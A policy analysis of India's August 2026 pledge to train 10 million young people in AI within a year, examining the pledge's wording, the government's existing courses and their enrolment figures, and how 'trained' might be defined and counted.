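# India's plan to train 10 million young people in AI within a year

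## What Modi announced and what was left open

In his Independence Day address from the Red Fort in Delhi on 15 August 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a government target of training 10 million young people in artificial intelligence (AI) within one year. If the year is counted from the speech, it ends around 15 August 2027. Officials had announced AI training targets before, and the government already offered free AI courses, but this target came from the prime minister himself and had a deadline.

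Indian sources usually write the number as "one crore youth". A crore is 10 million and a lakh is 100,000. Indians count money the same way, so a budget of 1,000 crore rupees is 10 billion rupees.

Two central ministries already teach AI to the public, and either could end up running the new plan. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI programme, which covers computing power, data, models and training. The Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship (MSDE) runs most of the national schemes for vocational training.

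### The wording of the promise

Modi spoke in Hindi, and the English versions of his pledge differ on what he promised. Xinhua's *India's Modi announces nationwide AI-skilling program on 80th Independence Day* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, quotes him as saying "we will train one crore (10 million) young people in AI skills". ThePrint's *What PM Modi’s Independence Day speech has for Indian tech, innovation* (2026) translates the sentence as "we will work to provide AI skill training to one crore youth", and Press Trust of India's *Modi unveils AI skilling push for one crore youth* (2026) quotes him in nearly identical words. The difference will matter to whoever judges the result, because the second wording promises an effort rather than a result, and a government could claim to have provided training to someone who signed up for a course and never finished it.

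The Prime Minister's Office published two English accounts, which differ on how firm the commitment is. PMINDIA's *PM announces AI skilling of 1 crore youth in one year*, a list of the day's main announcements, says the young people "would be trained in AI skills over the next one year". PMINDIA's *PM addresses the nation from the ramparts of Red Fort*, a much longer account of the speech, gives Modi's words as "We will aggressively work to train one crore youth for AI skills".

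The exact wording of the longer account is hard to rely on. Its quotations repeatedly use the word "aggressively", on subjects from 6G to children's sport. The two official documents also disagree about semiconductor plants. The list has five to eight more plants opening over seven or eight years, while the longer account has seven or eight opening within one to two years. ThePrint's translation agrees with the list. The original Hindi is the better source for the precise commitment.

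Three of the four direct quotations contain "work to", so the softer wording is probably closer to what Modi said. Still, the headline the office chose for its own list omits "work to" and describes 10 million people acquiring AI skills in a year, so it seems fair to hold the government to that.

Modi gave the rapid spread of AI as the reason for the plan. He reminded the crowd that India had recently hosted the AI Impact Summit, which the newspaper Punjabi Jagran, in its report on the speech, dates to February 2026. (ThePrint mistakenly wrote as if the summit were still to come.) He said the training would give young Indians the capability to lead in AI.

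That aim is hard to reconcile with the target of 10 million people in a year, or about 27,400 a day. The courses most likely to take people in at that rate are short and online, and a short online course does not make anyone a leader in AI. QS's *India's AI skills ambition*, a commentary from the company behind the QS university rankings, argues that what "AI skilled" means matters as much as how many people are trained. It calls writing a good prompt useful but only the first layer of capability, below the ability to define a problem, decide where AI can help with it, and question what the AI produces.

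### Where the promise sat in the speech

The address lasted about 75 minutes and was Modi's thirteenth from the Red Fort in as many years, according to The Pioneer's *PM’s seven streams to power India’s 2047 journey* (2026). Its theme was "Viksit Bharat", a developed India by 2047, 100 years after independence. Modi set out seven streams, or "Sapta Dhara", for reaching that goal: manufacturing, agriculture and food processing, technology and innovation, transport infrastructure, defence, the green and blue economy (clean energy and the oceans), and soft power, including yoga, tourism, animation and gaming. AI belongs to the technology stream, along with quantum computing, space, robotics and an Indian-made 6G network. Modi wanted India to become a hub of innovation in these fields and no longer just a market for other countries' products.

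Press Trust of India reported the training promise as part of this technology agenda. In the longer account on PMINDIA, it comes after all seven streams, in a part of the speech about young people. Modi made the promise just after discussing startups, new universities and the Atal Tinkering Labs, a programme meant to draw children towards technology, and soon before turning to free exam coaching and a search for sporting talent. The order suggests that the office sees the 10 million more as an offer to young people than as an estimate of the workers Indian industry will need, and no such estimate accompanies the number.

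Modi's other large offer to young people was free online coaching for competitive exams. Many young Indians prepare for these exams at private coaching classes, which are expensive and often far from home. Modi argued that free online coaching would spare poor and middle-class families the fees and let students stay with their parents while they study. Some coverage gave the coaching more prominence than the AI training. New India Samachar, the government's own magazine, mentioned Sapta Dhara and free coaching in its headline on the speech but not AI.

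### The protests before the speech

Sobhan (2026), in *India*, a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, described street protests by young people in July, a month before the announcement. A group that called itself the Cockroach Janta Party led the protests, which were over leaked exam papers and alleged irregularities in recruitment. They ended when the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resigned. Sobhan called the protests the biggest challenge the Modi government had faced since it came to power in 2014, and interpreted the AI promise as an attempt to appease young people.

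The Pioneer, a Delhi daily, gave much the same reading in gentler language. It described the speech as outreach to "Gen Z" after the protests at Jantar Mantar, the capital's usual protest site, and counted more than 50 references to youth. Other outlets left the protests out of their reports on the promise. ThePrint presented the promise as a big push for AI education, and Press Trust of India presented it as part of preparing young people for an economy that runs on AI.

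Supporters took the promise as a sign of confidence in them. In *'Youth consider PM Modi as their idol'* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS quoted Deepika Jha, joint secretary of the Delhi University Students' Union, who said she was "definitely standing with him on this". A second student, whom the agency did not name, called Modi tech-friendly and an idol of India's youth. These comments came from two students at one university on the afternoon of the speech, so they show how admirers heard the promise but very little about young people in general.

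The case that the promise was meant to appease protesters rests on its timing and on what was announced alongside it, both of which are suggestive. The government had just lost its education minister to a youth protest and had good reason to offer the young something big and quick. But it could also have wanted a workforce that understands AI, and nothing in the speech separates the two motives. AI training does not directly address what the protesters were angry about, because it does not stop exam papers from leaking or, by itself, create jobs.

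In the speech, Modi also warned of "intellectual Naxals", a phrase that borrows the name of India's Maoist insurgents, and said the country had to identify and isolate them to connect young people with the mainstream. Sobhan noted that Modi did not say whom he meant, and that his party has previously used a similar label for academics, journalists and political opponents.

### What the government did not specify

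The official list on PMINDIA has seven announcements, with AI training at the top. The AI item includes a number of people, a deadline and a purpose. The sports talent search is for children aged five to 15 in villages, cities and schools. The free coaching item includes a rough method, in which the government will bring together teachers and digital public infrastructure, meaning state-backed online systems of the kind India already uses for payments. The nuclear target includes a capacity, a year and a number of reactors.

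Neither the list nor Modi's sentence in the speech settles any of the following:

- Who is responsible. Both MeitY and MSDE run AI courses, and with no ministry in charge it is unclear who will have to produce a total in August 2027.
- What it will cost. Without a budget nobody can tell whether the government means to pay for teachers and classrooms or to direct people to websites it already has.
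- Who counts as young. The promise could cover schoolchildren, university students or people already at work.
- What they will learn. "AI skills" might mean a basic grasp of what AI is and where it fails, the use of AI in a particular occupation, or the ability to build AI systems.
- How long they will study. MeitY's free online course, YUVA AI for All, takes 4.5 hours. If 10 million people took it, they would study for 45 million hours between them; a 40-hour course would need 400 million.
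- What they will have at the end. There is no mention of a test or a certificate, nor of whether the government will count people who enrol, people who finish or people who pass.
- Whether existing courses count. MSDE began a set of online courses called Skilling for AI Readiness (SOAR) in July 2025, and MeitY launched YUVA AI for All that November.

Whether existing courses count could change the size of the task more than any other open question. If the total includes learners from before 15 August 2026, the government began the year with part of the work done. If only new learners count but they can take existing courses, the job is mostly publicity and enrolment. If the training itself must be new, someone has to design it, find instructors or a platform, and recruit 10 million people within the same twelve months. Modi's words are consistent with all three possibilities.

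The plan also has no interim milestones. A milestone such as 2 million people trained by the end of 2026 would let outsiders see early whether the effort was on course to reach 10 million by August 2027. Without one, the government could wait until the final week to report any progress without breaking its promise.

None of the seven items on the official list has a ministry or a budget attached, and the coaching offer has no start date. A speech from the Red Fort would not be expected to include scheme guidelines, and governments commonly announce schemes before writing the rules. The gaps would be unremarkable if officials had filled them in the following weeks.

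### What officials have added since August

Three news searches on 6 December 2026 found no central plan for reaching the 10 million. The searches did not cover replies in Parliament's winter session or MeitY's own notices, so the press may have missed one. By that date, 113 of the 365 days had passed. A programme starting from zero the next day would have to train about 39,700 people a day to finish on time.

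What did turn up is a handful of official statements and smaller programmes, none with a stated connection to the target.

The earliest came on 23 August, eight days after the speech, when the National Skill Development Corporation, which works under MSDE's guidance, announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, and a firm called Cultus Education. According to IANS's *Empowering tier 2, tier 3 youth with future skills* (2026), 150,000 learners will get basic AI and cloud literacy from Amazon's digital training material, and 10,000 participants will get intensive training aimed at a job. The programme concentrates on smaller cities. Jayant Chaudhary, the minister of state for skill development, linked it to the goal of a developed India by 2047. Even if all 150,000 learners counted towards Modi's promise, they would make up 1.5% of it. The programme offers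 only one intensive place for every 15 basic ones, despite the backing of a large technology company.

Modi spoke about AI and skills again on 21 November, at the fifth National Skill Convocation, a ceremony for vocational education in Lucknow. He reassured the audience that, whatever people say about AI, "no one can take away the livelihood of a person who possesses skills". According to The New Indian Express' *'No one can take away livelihood of skilled people'* (2026), he put students of the Industrial Training Institutes (ITIs), India's vocational schools for trades, on a level with those at the Indian Institutes of Technology, its elite engineering colleges. He also called for the ITIs to modernise what they teach, as Banerjee (2026) reported in *PM Modi Says AI Cannot Take Away Jobs From Skilled Workers* for the Free Press Journal.

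The New Indian Express article on the convocation gives no progress figure and does not mention the 10 million target. The event would have been a natural occasion for an update, since it came three months into the year and in front of the skills establishment. The New Indian Express does report Modi saying that skilled people will command more respect than those who merely hold certificates. By that standard, 10 million certificates would not be enough to show that he had kept his promise.

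Three days later the Prime Minister's Office promoted an article by Chaudhary on social media, again about vocational training in the age of AI. The minister's main example was PM-SETU, a scheme to upgrade 1,000 ITIs at a cost of 600 billion rupees. IANS's summary of the article, *PM Modi highlights India’s growing focus on skill development* (2026), does not mention the AI training target. PM-SETU is still a useful comparison. Modi launched it at the 2025 convocation with the budget and number of institutes already fixed, and a year later it had approved investment plans for 15 clusters, each with a company as its main partner. Rebuilding workshops is slower than putting a course online, but getting to approved plans took about as long as Modi allowed for training 10 million people.

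The most detailed plan so far is from Gujarat, the state Modi led as chief minister before he became prime minister. On 30 November IANS reported that Gujarat intends to train 500,000 young people in AI over the next year. IANS's *Three-tier mechanism to oversee Gujarat's plan to train five lakh youth* (2026) describes a committee under the chief secretary, the state's top civil servant, that gives policy direction, and another under the secretary of the science and technology department that runs the programme. Each district also has a committee, chaired by the collector, who heads the local administration. The training has three levels: foundation and literacy, applied skills, and advanced skills for industry. About 450,000 state employees will get separate AI training through an existing online system for civil servants.

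Gujarat has named the officials in charge and sketched a curriculum, which is more than the central government had done in any announcement that reached the news. The state also said it will set measurable targets and monitor them. IANS reported no budget, age range, course hours or test, and did not report how the 500,000 people would be divided among the three levels. That division would reveal the most about the plan's ambition, since the state could reach the same total with an even split or with 490,000 people in the literacy course and 10,000 in the other two.

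IANS did not link the Gujarat plan to Modi's target, but the state has roughly 5% of India's population, and its target of 500,000 trainees is exactly 5% of 10 million. If the central government has asked each state for a proportional share, that would be a rough delivery plan, but there is no public sign of such a request. A year from 30 November 2026 ends three and a half months after Modi's deadline, so Gujarat could meet its own target and still have some trainees finish too late to count towards his.

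## Deciding who counts as trained, and from what starting point

Gujarat's plan divides AI training into three levels. The central government will have to make a similar choice, and also decide which stage of a course counts, which ages are "young", and whether to count people or course records. Depending on these choices, the government had either trained nearly 10 million people before Modi spoke or would have to train hundreds of times as many people as its main skill scheme has trained in AI so far.

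### Basic literacy, use at work or building AI

QS proposes training levels much like Gujarat's, starting with basic AI literacy, then applying AI in an academic subject or occupation, and then building models, applications, datasets or new businesses.

The argument for counting AI literacy as training is that it can reach many people. A free online course costs little more to run for 10 million learners than for 1 million, and a basic grasp of AI is useful in almost any job. But a 4.5-hour course leaves little time to practise on a real task.

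QS cites Singapore as an example of applied training. Singapore wants to develop 100,000 "AI bilingual" workers, who know their own profession and enough AI to change how they work in it. An accountant or lawyer learns to use AI on a piece of their normal work while staying responsible for the result. This is probably more useful to an employer than a general introduction, but each occupation needs its own material and knowledgeable teachers, and Singapore's target is a hundredth of the number Modi promised. QS, which ranks universities, wants them to have a central role in India, but the case for tying AI to an occupation applies equally to the ITIs.

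Training people to build AI would most closely match Modi's talk of leadership, but 10 million is far more builders than the industry thinks India needs. *AI in Education* (2026), a paper from the government's Press Information Bureau, cites an estimate by the industry body Nasscom that India had 600,000 to 650,000 AI professionals in 2024 and will need over 1.25 million by 2027. The shortfall of about 600,000 is 6% of Modi's 10 million target.

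The government has no estimate of its own to help it decide how many people it needs at each level. On 10 August 2026, five days before the speech, skills minister Jayant Chaudhary told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government had not specifically assessed the demand for AI skills or the shortage of trained workers. Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026) reported the reply.

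Possible programmes can be compared by learner-hours, the number of learners multiplied by the hours each one studies. The table applies this measure to five courses the government already runs or supports. The hours for SOAR and the National Skill Training Institutes come from PIB's March paper. Those for AI Careers for Women, a programme for students at rural colleges, come from PIB's *Empowering India's Skill Ecosystem* (2026).

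| Course | Hours per learner | Hours for 10 million learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YUVA AI for All | 4.5 | 45 million |
| One SOAR module for school students | 15 | 150 million |
| SOAR module for teachers | 45 | 450 million |
| AI Careers for Women | 320 | 3.2 billion |
| AI course at National Skill Training Institutes | 1,200 | 12 billion |

The government could announce "10 million trained" for any of these rows, although the last involves about 267 times as much study as the first. A mixed programme is even harder to judge from the headline number. If 9.9 million people took the 4.5-hour course and 100,000 took the 320-hour one, 1% of the learners would account for 42% of the roughly 77 million hours of study.

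An official whose only target is a headcount has a reason to drop those 100,000 places, because the same number of hours would put 7.1 million people through the short course. (Hours are a crude measure, since an hour with a teacher costs far more than an hour of video and may teach more.) Publishing a separate total for each level would remove most of that incentive. India could use its existing National Skills Qualifications Framework, which sorts qualifications into eight levels by what the learner can do at the end.

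### Enrolled, trained, assessed or certified

MSDE already publishes separate counts for four stages of its main short-course scheme, Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY). According to Business Standard, 53,449 people had enrolled for AI-related job roles under the scheme's fourth version by 30 June 2026. The ministry counted 39,104 of them as trained, 28,345 as assessed and 25,466 as certified. The number enrolled is more than twice the number certified.

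Most enrolled candidates without a certificate had not been assessed. More than a quarter of those who enrolled had not reached the "trained" stage, and more than a quarter of those who had reached it had not been assessed. About 90% of the people assessed had a certificate. The share of enrolled candidates with a certificate ranged by job from 71.9% for AI DevOps engineers, who deploy and maintain software, to 31.9% for AI data quality analysts, the role with the most candidates. Some people were presumably still studying on 30 June, so the final rates should be higher.

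If 10 million young people enrolled and progressed at these rates, about 4.8 million would earn certificates. To certify 10 million, the government would need about 21 million enrolments. A short online course could do better or worse than PMKVY, whose courses prepare people for specific jobs, but the numbers differ so much between stages that the plan needs to define which stage counts as trained.

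MSDE, then, uses "trained" to mean more than enrolled but less than assessed. MeitY uses the word more loosely. It runs FutureSkills PRIME, an online platform for digital skills, with Nasscom. In August 2026 the platform had more than 3.4 million registered candidates, of whom more than 2.3 million had "enrolled/trained", according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Government Highlights Digital India Initiatives for Strengthening Digital Infrastructure* (2026). That second figure combines people who started a course with people who finished one. QS puts the number who completed training and certification at more than 1.3 million. If MeitY reports on Modi's promise in the same way, nobody will be able to tell how many of the 10 million finished a course.

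Enrolment is the easiest stage to count and measures how far the publicity has reached, but people learn nothing by signing up. Completion is better evidence of training, though on a video course it may only mean that the video played to the end. Learners can put a certificate on a job application, but how much it proves depends on the course. YUVA AI for All gives one to everybody who completes it, whereas PMKVY assesses learners first.

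The number of people who pass a test seems the best headline figure, because it is the only one of the four counts that requires people to have learned something. It would also grow the most slowly, which a government with a one-year deadline may not like. If the government published all four counts each month, as MSDE could already do for PMKVY, it could show early progress on enrolment without counting enrolled people as trained.

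### Which ages count as young

The government uses several definitions of youth. MY Bharat, its national platform for young people, is for those aged 15 to 29 and had more than 22 million registered users in July 2026, according to PIB's *Empowering Youth, Transforming India* (2026). YuvAI, an AI training initiative that the IndiaAI Mission runs with Meta, is for students and developers aged 18 to 30. SOAR starts in Class 6, when pupils are usually about 11. YUVA AI for All is also meant for parents and senior citizens, according to PIB's March paper, although "yuva" is Hindi for "young person".

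The strongest case is for the 15 to 29 range, which the government already uses and which covers older school pupils, college students and people in their first jobs. It would leave out anyone over 29 who takes a course meant for all citizens. It would also leave out SOAR's youngest pupils, which seems acceptable for a promise about leading in AI. A range of 18 to 30 would tie the promise more closely to work but leave out pupils in their last years of school, when many Indians choose what to study.

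Whatever the age range, the platforms need to collect each learner's date of birth at registration. If they did not collect it from people who enrolled before the speech, officials cannot work out how many of those people were young.

### The targets of November 2025 and January 2026

Nine months before the speech, MeitY had already launched YUVA AI for All, aiming to give ten million citizens foundational AI skills, according to the state broadcaster's report *Government launches YUVA AI for ALL free national AI learning course* (News On AIR). The website Aguli (2025) carried the announcement on 19 November 2025, with no deadline.

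The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a much smaller figure when he launched the National AI Literacy Program at an AI conference in Jaipur on 6 January 2026. He said that 1 million young people and small entrepreneurs would receive AI skills within a year, according to News On AIR's *Mega skilling drive launched to provide AI knowledge to 10 lakh youth* (2026). The programme's main course is YUVA AI for All. A week later, the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *YUVA AI for All a significant step towards democratising access to AI* (2026) quoted him as expecting the programme to "mobilize" 1 million learners in the next year, which could mean anything from signing up to passing.

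The January figure does not seem to have replaced the November one. In March, PIB still gave YUVA AI for All's target as 10 million citizens, again with no date. The simplest explanation is that MeitY wanted 10 million people eventually and 1 million in the first year, though no official has said so in these announcements.

Modi's promise is ten times the January target and the same size as the November one, but it adds a one-year deadline and covers only young people. It also drops the word "foundational", which may or may not mean that he had more than AI literacy in mind.

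### Two enrolment totals for one course

Reports differ on how much of this the government had already done. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*, a trade press article, gives YUVA AI for All about 0.13 million enrolments and 0.08 million completions. QS gives it 8.5 million enrolments by July 2026, about 66 times as many.

The smaller numbers come from a reply that Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave on 13 March 2026 in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. FinTech BizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* (2026) reproduces the text. Prasada reported 128,848 enrolments and 83,010 completions for the English and Hindi versions of the course combined on iGOT Karmayogi, the government's online training platform for its own employees. Construction World repeated the numbers without saying that they covered only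 this platform, so a reader would take them for the national total.

The larger number matches PIB's July paper on the skill system, which puts "total enrolment" at 8.527 million on 8 July 2026. PIB names two platforms, FutureSkills PRIME and iGOT, but does not divide the total between them or give any completion figures.

Both numbers refer to the same course, but the March number covers a single platform, while the July number, from almost four months later, appears to cover every platform. They do not contradict each other, but without a March total for all platforms, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from growth and how much from the wider scope.

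It is also unclear where the 8.5 million enrolments came from. FutureSkills PRIME had about 3.3 million registered users in July, according to PIB's count in the same paper. Even if all of them had enrolled in YUVA AI for All, more than 5 million enrolments would have come from somewhere else, unless people can take the course on FutureSkills PRIME without being counted as registered users. MeitY's January release also lists DIKSHA, the Education Ministry's online learning platform, and commercial education sites as places to take the course, and some of the enrolments could have come from any of these.

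Another possible source of the rise is iGOT, which had more than 17 million government employees on it by late July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026). In April, News On AIR (2026) reported that about 3.66 million employees had taken at least one AI-related course during a national learning drive. The Tea Board's *Indicative List of AI courses* (2026), which accompanied a government memorandum of 24 March, includes YUVA AI for All among the courses offered to them. A surge of civil servants taking the course in the spring would explain a good part of the rise, but without enrolment figures for each platform this is only a plausible guess.

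Teachers, police officers and clerks can benefit from learning about AI as much as anyone, but Modi promised to train young people, and many of these workers are well over 29. If they make up much of the 8.5 million, the government had reached fewer young people than the course's name and total suggest.

### Whether the August promise is an expansion

The target is not very demanding if enrolling in a literacy course counts as being trained. YUVA AI for All gained an average of about 36,900 enrolments a day from its launch on 19 November 2025 to 8 July 2026. Modi's promise of 10 million in a year requires 27,400 a day, so the government could start again from zero on 15 August and meet the target at three-quarters of its earlier pace.

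If earlier enrolments also count, little remained to be done. On 8 July the course was 1.47 million enrolments short of 10 million, and at its average pace it would have reached 10 million around 17 August, two days after the speech. The actual pace may have differed, because enrolments could have come in bursts and the easiest people to reach have probably signed up already. Even so, 10 million enrolments would hardly be a sharp expansion of a programme that had recorded 8.5 million in under eight months.

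Training aimed at a job, by contrast, starts from a much lower base. PMKVY's fourth version had trained 39,104 people for AI roles by June 2026, and ten million is about 256 times that. The total also appears to be growing very slowly. PIB's March paper reports 36,584 people trained in AI under the same version by 30 June 2025. If both figures were counted the same way, PMKVY added only 2,520 in the following year, or about seven a day.

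PMKVY has never trained people this fast either, even across all its trades combined. It has trained more than 16.4 million people since 2015, according to PIB's August paper on youth, or roughly 1.5 million a year. To train 10 million to that standard in one year, the government would have to train nearly seven times as many people as the whole scheme does in an average year, and in a subject where the scheme has had few trainees so far.

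Completion of a literacy course falls somewhere in between, but there is too little data to judge the plan by that measure. PIB gave no completion figure with its July total, and the 83,010 completions on iGOT in March cover only one group of learners. The promised number is ten times what Vaishnaw announced in January, but it greatly expands what the government was already doing only if "trained" means more than enrolled in a short course.

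### Counting each person once

An enrolment is a record that somebody started a course, and one person can create several. For example, a 27-year-old teacher at a government school might sign up for YUVA AI for All on FutureSkills PRIME and give up halfway. Some months later, her department might ask its staff to learn about AI on iGOT, where she opens the English version, finds it difficult, switches to the Hindi version and finishes. MeitY would then have three enrolments and one completion from one person. If she then took SOAR's module for teachers, MSDE would have an enrolment too, and a government that added the two ministries' totals would count her four times.

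The available records suggest that someone who enrols in two language versions can be counted twice. The Tea Board lists the English and Hindi versions on iGOT as separate courses, each lasting 3 hours 50 minutes. In March, Prasada added their enrolments together and did not mention removing people who appeared in both. MeitY planned versions in 11 languages, so there may be more chances for double counting as they come out.

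Double counting is greatest when officials add up completions across many courses. In the April learning drive, 4.6 million government employees completed at least one course. News On AIR reported that frontline workers accounted for 14.8 million course completions, nearly 47% of the total, which implies about 31 million completions overall, or roughly seven per person. Employees were allowed to take several courses, but reporting completions as people trained would have inflated the result about sevenfold. The 8.5 million figure for YUVA AI for All is probably inflated much less, because most people have little reason to take the same course twice, but MeitY has not published the number of distinct learners.

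Prasada's March reply also reported 7.3 million enrolments and 5.4 million completions on iGOT across 176 courses in "Artificial Intelligence and emerging technologies". These figures don't show how many people were trained in AI, because they count enrolments and completions rather than people and include courses on other subjects. About a third of the courses on the attached list concern cybersecurity, most with no mention of AI in the title, and one covers the "Process of Recoupment in Indian Railways". The list also repeats nine titles.

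A counting rule that deals with these problems could be fairly short:

> A person should count as trained on the day they first pass the test for an AI course on a published list, if they were aged 15 to 29 on 15 August 2026 and that day falls between 15 August 2026 and 15 August 2027. Each person should count only once, even if they take more courses or repeat the same course on another platform or in another language.

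Under this rule, the teacher counts once, when she passes the test at the end of the Hindi version. If she later passes an applied course, she moves from the literacy column to the applied column and the total stays the same. The government could still publish raw enrolments next to the number of people. It could also count learners from before the speech, as long as it listed them on a separate line and did not present them as new.

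Applying the rule requires every platform to record the same identifier for the same person. The Automated Permanent Academic Account Registry (APAAR) is a good candidate because it gives each student an ID that collects academic and skill credits throughout their education. PIB reported more than 352.7 million APAAR IDs in August 2026. An earlier PIB report counted only verified IDs and put them at 154.8 million at the end of March, so the government may have to check some IDs before relying on them.

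Each platform would send a single office the ID, course and pass date of every successful learner. For each ID, the office would keep the earliest pass for the overall total and the highest level for the breakdown, and discard the rest. Young people who left education before they received an APAAR ID would need another way to be counted. DigiLocker, the government's online store for personal documents, has more than 716 million registered users and might work, but the office would then have to recognise when an APAAR ID and a DigiLocker account belong to the same person.

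India's 2023 data protection law allows organisations to process personal data only with consent or for certain legitimate uses, so the safest time to ask learners for permission to match their records is when they enrol. For people who signed up before a matching system existed, the platforms could compare names, dates of birth and phone numbers. This would miss people who have changed their number and could merge the records of two people who share a family phone. It also would not detect invented trainees who have their own IDs; finding them requires a different kind of check.

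## Teaching through free online courses

India's classroom programmes are too small to train 10 million people in a year, or about 27,400 a day. The ITIs had 1.47 million students in 2025–26, according to New India Samachar (2026), so teaching AI to all of them would reach only 15% of the 10 million. PMKVY reached even fewer people. Careers360 reported that the scheme certified about 305,000 that year across all trades, against MSDE's target of 3 million.

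Online courses have come much closer to the target. In a reply to the Lok Sabha on 12 August 2026, Jitin Prasada said that more than 6.1 million government officials had finished at least one AI course on iGOT and that more than 2.65 million people had completed YUVA AI for All across its platforms, according to Kashmir Life's *786 Jammu Kashmir Candidates Trained in AI, 416 Certified Under FutureSkills PRIME*. Completions of YUVA AI for All have averaged about 10,000 a day since the course opened, or 3.6 million a year. A free online course is therefore the only existing channel of roughly the right size, but people would have to complete this one nearly three times as fast to reach 10 million in a year.

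### YUVA AI for All from sign-up to certificate

Anyone who can read and write may take the course. FutureSkills Prime's *Yuva AI for All*, the course page on MeitY's platform, lists farmers and homemakers among the intended learners, alongside students and professionals. Two technologists, Jaspreet Bindra and Anuj Magazine of AI & Beyond, created it for the IndiaAI Mission. A learner who wants a certificate registers on FutureSkills PRIME or a partner site, enrols, and works through six modules at any pace:

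1. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* covers how AI developed, where people already meet it, and what it can and cannot do.
2. *The Technology Behind Artificial Intelligence* explains how machines learn from data and teaches CRAFT, a formula for writing prompts.
3. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Learn and Create* has guided demonstrations of popular tools for studying, summarising and analysing data.
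4. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Think and Plan* applies the tools to projects, drafts and decisions.
5. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics* deals with risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and introduces a framework called FAST for responsible use.
6. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* looks at careers and at AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking tickets.

The course lasts 4.5 hours, so each module averages about 45 minutes. The IndiaAI Mission has also put the videos on YouTube, where viewers get no certificate. Some people will therefore learn from the course without being counted in any total.

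The amount of testing depends on the platform. On Coursera, an American course site, *YUVA AI for ALL* has 11 assignments spread over its modules. Coursera expects the course to take nine hours, twice MeitY's figure. About 50,400 people had enrolled in this version by June 2026, well under 1% of the national total. MeitY does not mention a pass mark for the government certificate in its announcements.

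The National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology (NIELIT), a training body under MeitY, got approval in early 2026 to offer a stricter version of the course as a formal qualification with an exam. NIELIT's *Yuva AI for All* (2026), the approval file, describes a multiple-choice exam worth 25 marks, with a pass mark of 50%. Candidates take it online while a remote proctor checks their identity card and watches their camera feed and screen. Those who pass earn 0.15 of an academic credit.

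The course videos are available in Hindi and ten other Indian languages, but the exam is only in English. The list of outcomes that share the 25 marks leaves out ethics and AI agents, although the course teaches both. The file promises "hands-on use" of tools like ChatGPT but allots no practical hours or marks, so a candidate can pass without ever writing a prompt.

The exam's main weakness for Modi's purposes is its small scale. NIELIT projected 500 candidates a year, or one for every 20,000 people in the target. If MeitY wanted to count passes, it would need to translate and greatly expand this exam, or build another.

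### SOAR's modules for schools and teachers

MSDE designed SOAR for pupils in Classes 6 to 12 and their teachers. It began in July 2025 with three 15-hour modules for students and one 45-hour module for teachers, according to PIB's *SOAR* (2025). Learners take the modules at their own pace on the Skill India Digital Hub, the ministry's online platform.

The first student module, *AI to be Aware*, has ten hours of theory and five of practical work, and covers more than its name suggests. Nasscom's *AI to be Aware* (2025) allocates 15 of 100 marks to explaining what a firewall does, the same as for generative AI, prompts and everyday uses combined. AI ethics gets five. Students take a proctored online test with multiple-choice questions based on case studies, an awkward way to assess the practical skill that carries 30 marks. The marking scheme leaves the pass mark blank.

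*AI to Acquire*, one level up, has the same hours and split of marks, and adds emerging technologies (Nasscom, *AI to Acquire*, 2025). *AI to Aspire*, the next level, introduces programming concepts and AI careers. Learners must already hold a level 2 qualification to take it, according to the regulator's entry for the module, NCVET's *AI to Aspire*. A pupil who took all three modules would study for 45 hours, ten times as long as YUVA AI for All.

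In its second phase, MSDE approved 50 more specialised courses, 35 of them with defined credits. KNN India's *AI Skilling Gains Momentum As SOAR Enrolment Crosses 1.9 Lakh Mark* (2026) mentions applied machine learning, AI basics for furniture makers, and an introduction to "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and having AI write it). The occupational courses are closer to what an employer might want than anything in YUVA AI for All. But YUVA AI for All is also one of the 50, which is another way learners could be counted twice.

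SOAR is growing quickly from a small base. It had about 159,000 enrolments after six months, when President Droupadi Murmu launched a campaign to attract more, according to Northeast Herald's *President Murmu unveils ‘Skill the Nation Challenge’ to make India AI-savvy*. *AI joins India’s Skills Mission* (Narayan, 2026), on the trade site HRKatha, reported more than 517,000 enrolments by August 2026, or about 1,300 a day over SOAR's first 13 months.

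### FutureSkills PRIME and its old numbers

FutureSkills PRIME is a catalogue of courses that includes YUVA AI for All. MeitY set it up to retrain technology workers in ten fields, including AI, cybersecurity and blockchain. It has over 500 courses, according to *More than 15.78 lakh candidates benefited from the ‘FutureSkills PRIME’ programme* by IBEF, a government-backed trade promotion body. Learners register on the portal before choosing a course and enrolling, so the platform has separate totals for registrations and enrolments.

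Course completions on the platform appear to have almost quadrupled in eight months. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that 1.856 million people had signed up, 865,000 had enrolled or trained, and 337,000 had completed a course, according to Lokmat Times' *8.65 lakh Indians enrolled, trained in various emerging tech including AI* (2025). In August 2026 the same three totals were over 3.4 million, 2.3 million and 1.3 million.

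Much of the jump comes from outdated figures. IANS's *Over 18.56 lakh sign up for IT Ministry's skilling initiative* shows that Prasada had given Parliament the same sign-up and completion totals in July 2024, so the December 2025 figures were at least 17 months old. *Government surpasses digital literacy goal* (Bose, 2025) had already reported 2.279 million enrolled in July 2025. Completions grew by about 38,500 a month when measured from July 2024, but would seem to have grown by 120,000 a month if measured from December 2025.

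*FutureSkills PRIME benefits over 15.78 lakh candidates in IT sector* (Lokmat Times, 2025) reported another official count, also from December 2025, of 1.578 million people who had "benefitted". "Benefitted" might mean enrolled or trained, in which case the count fits between the other figures. IBEF's version turned 15.78 lakh into 15.78 million, ten times too many. Anyone tracking Modi's target will need the date of each total, which ministers' replies do not always include.

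The share of enrolled learners who completed a course also rose, from 39% to 57%, assuming the 865,000 figure dates from the same time as the figures given with it. A 4.5-hour course added to the platform in November 2025 could explain part of the rise, since people finish short courses more often. MeitY has not given a breakdown by course that would show whether it did.

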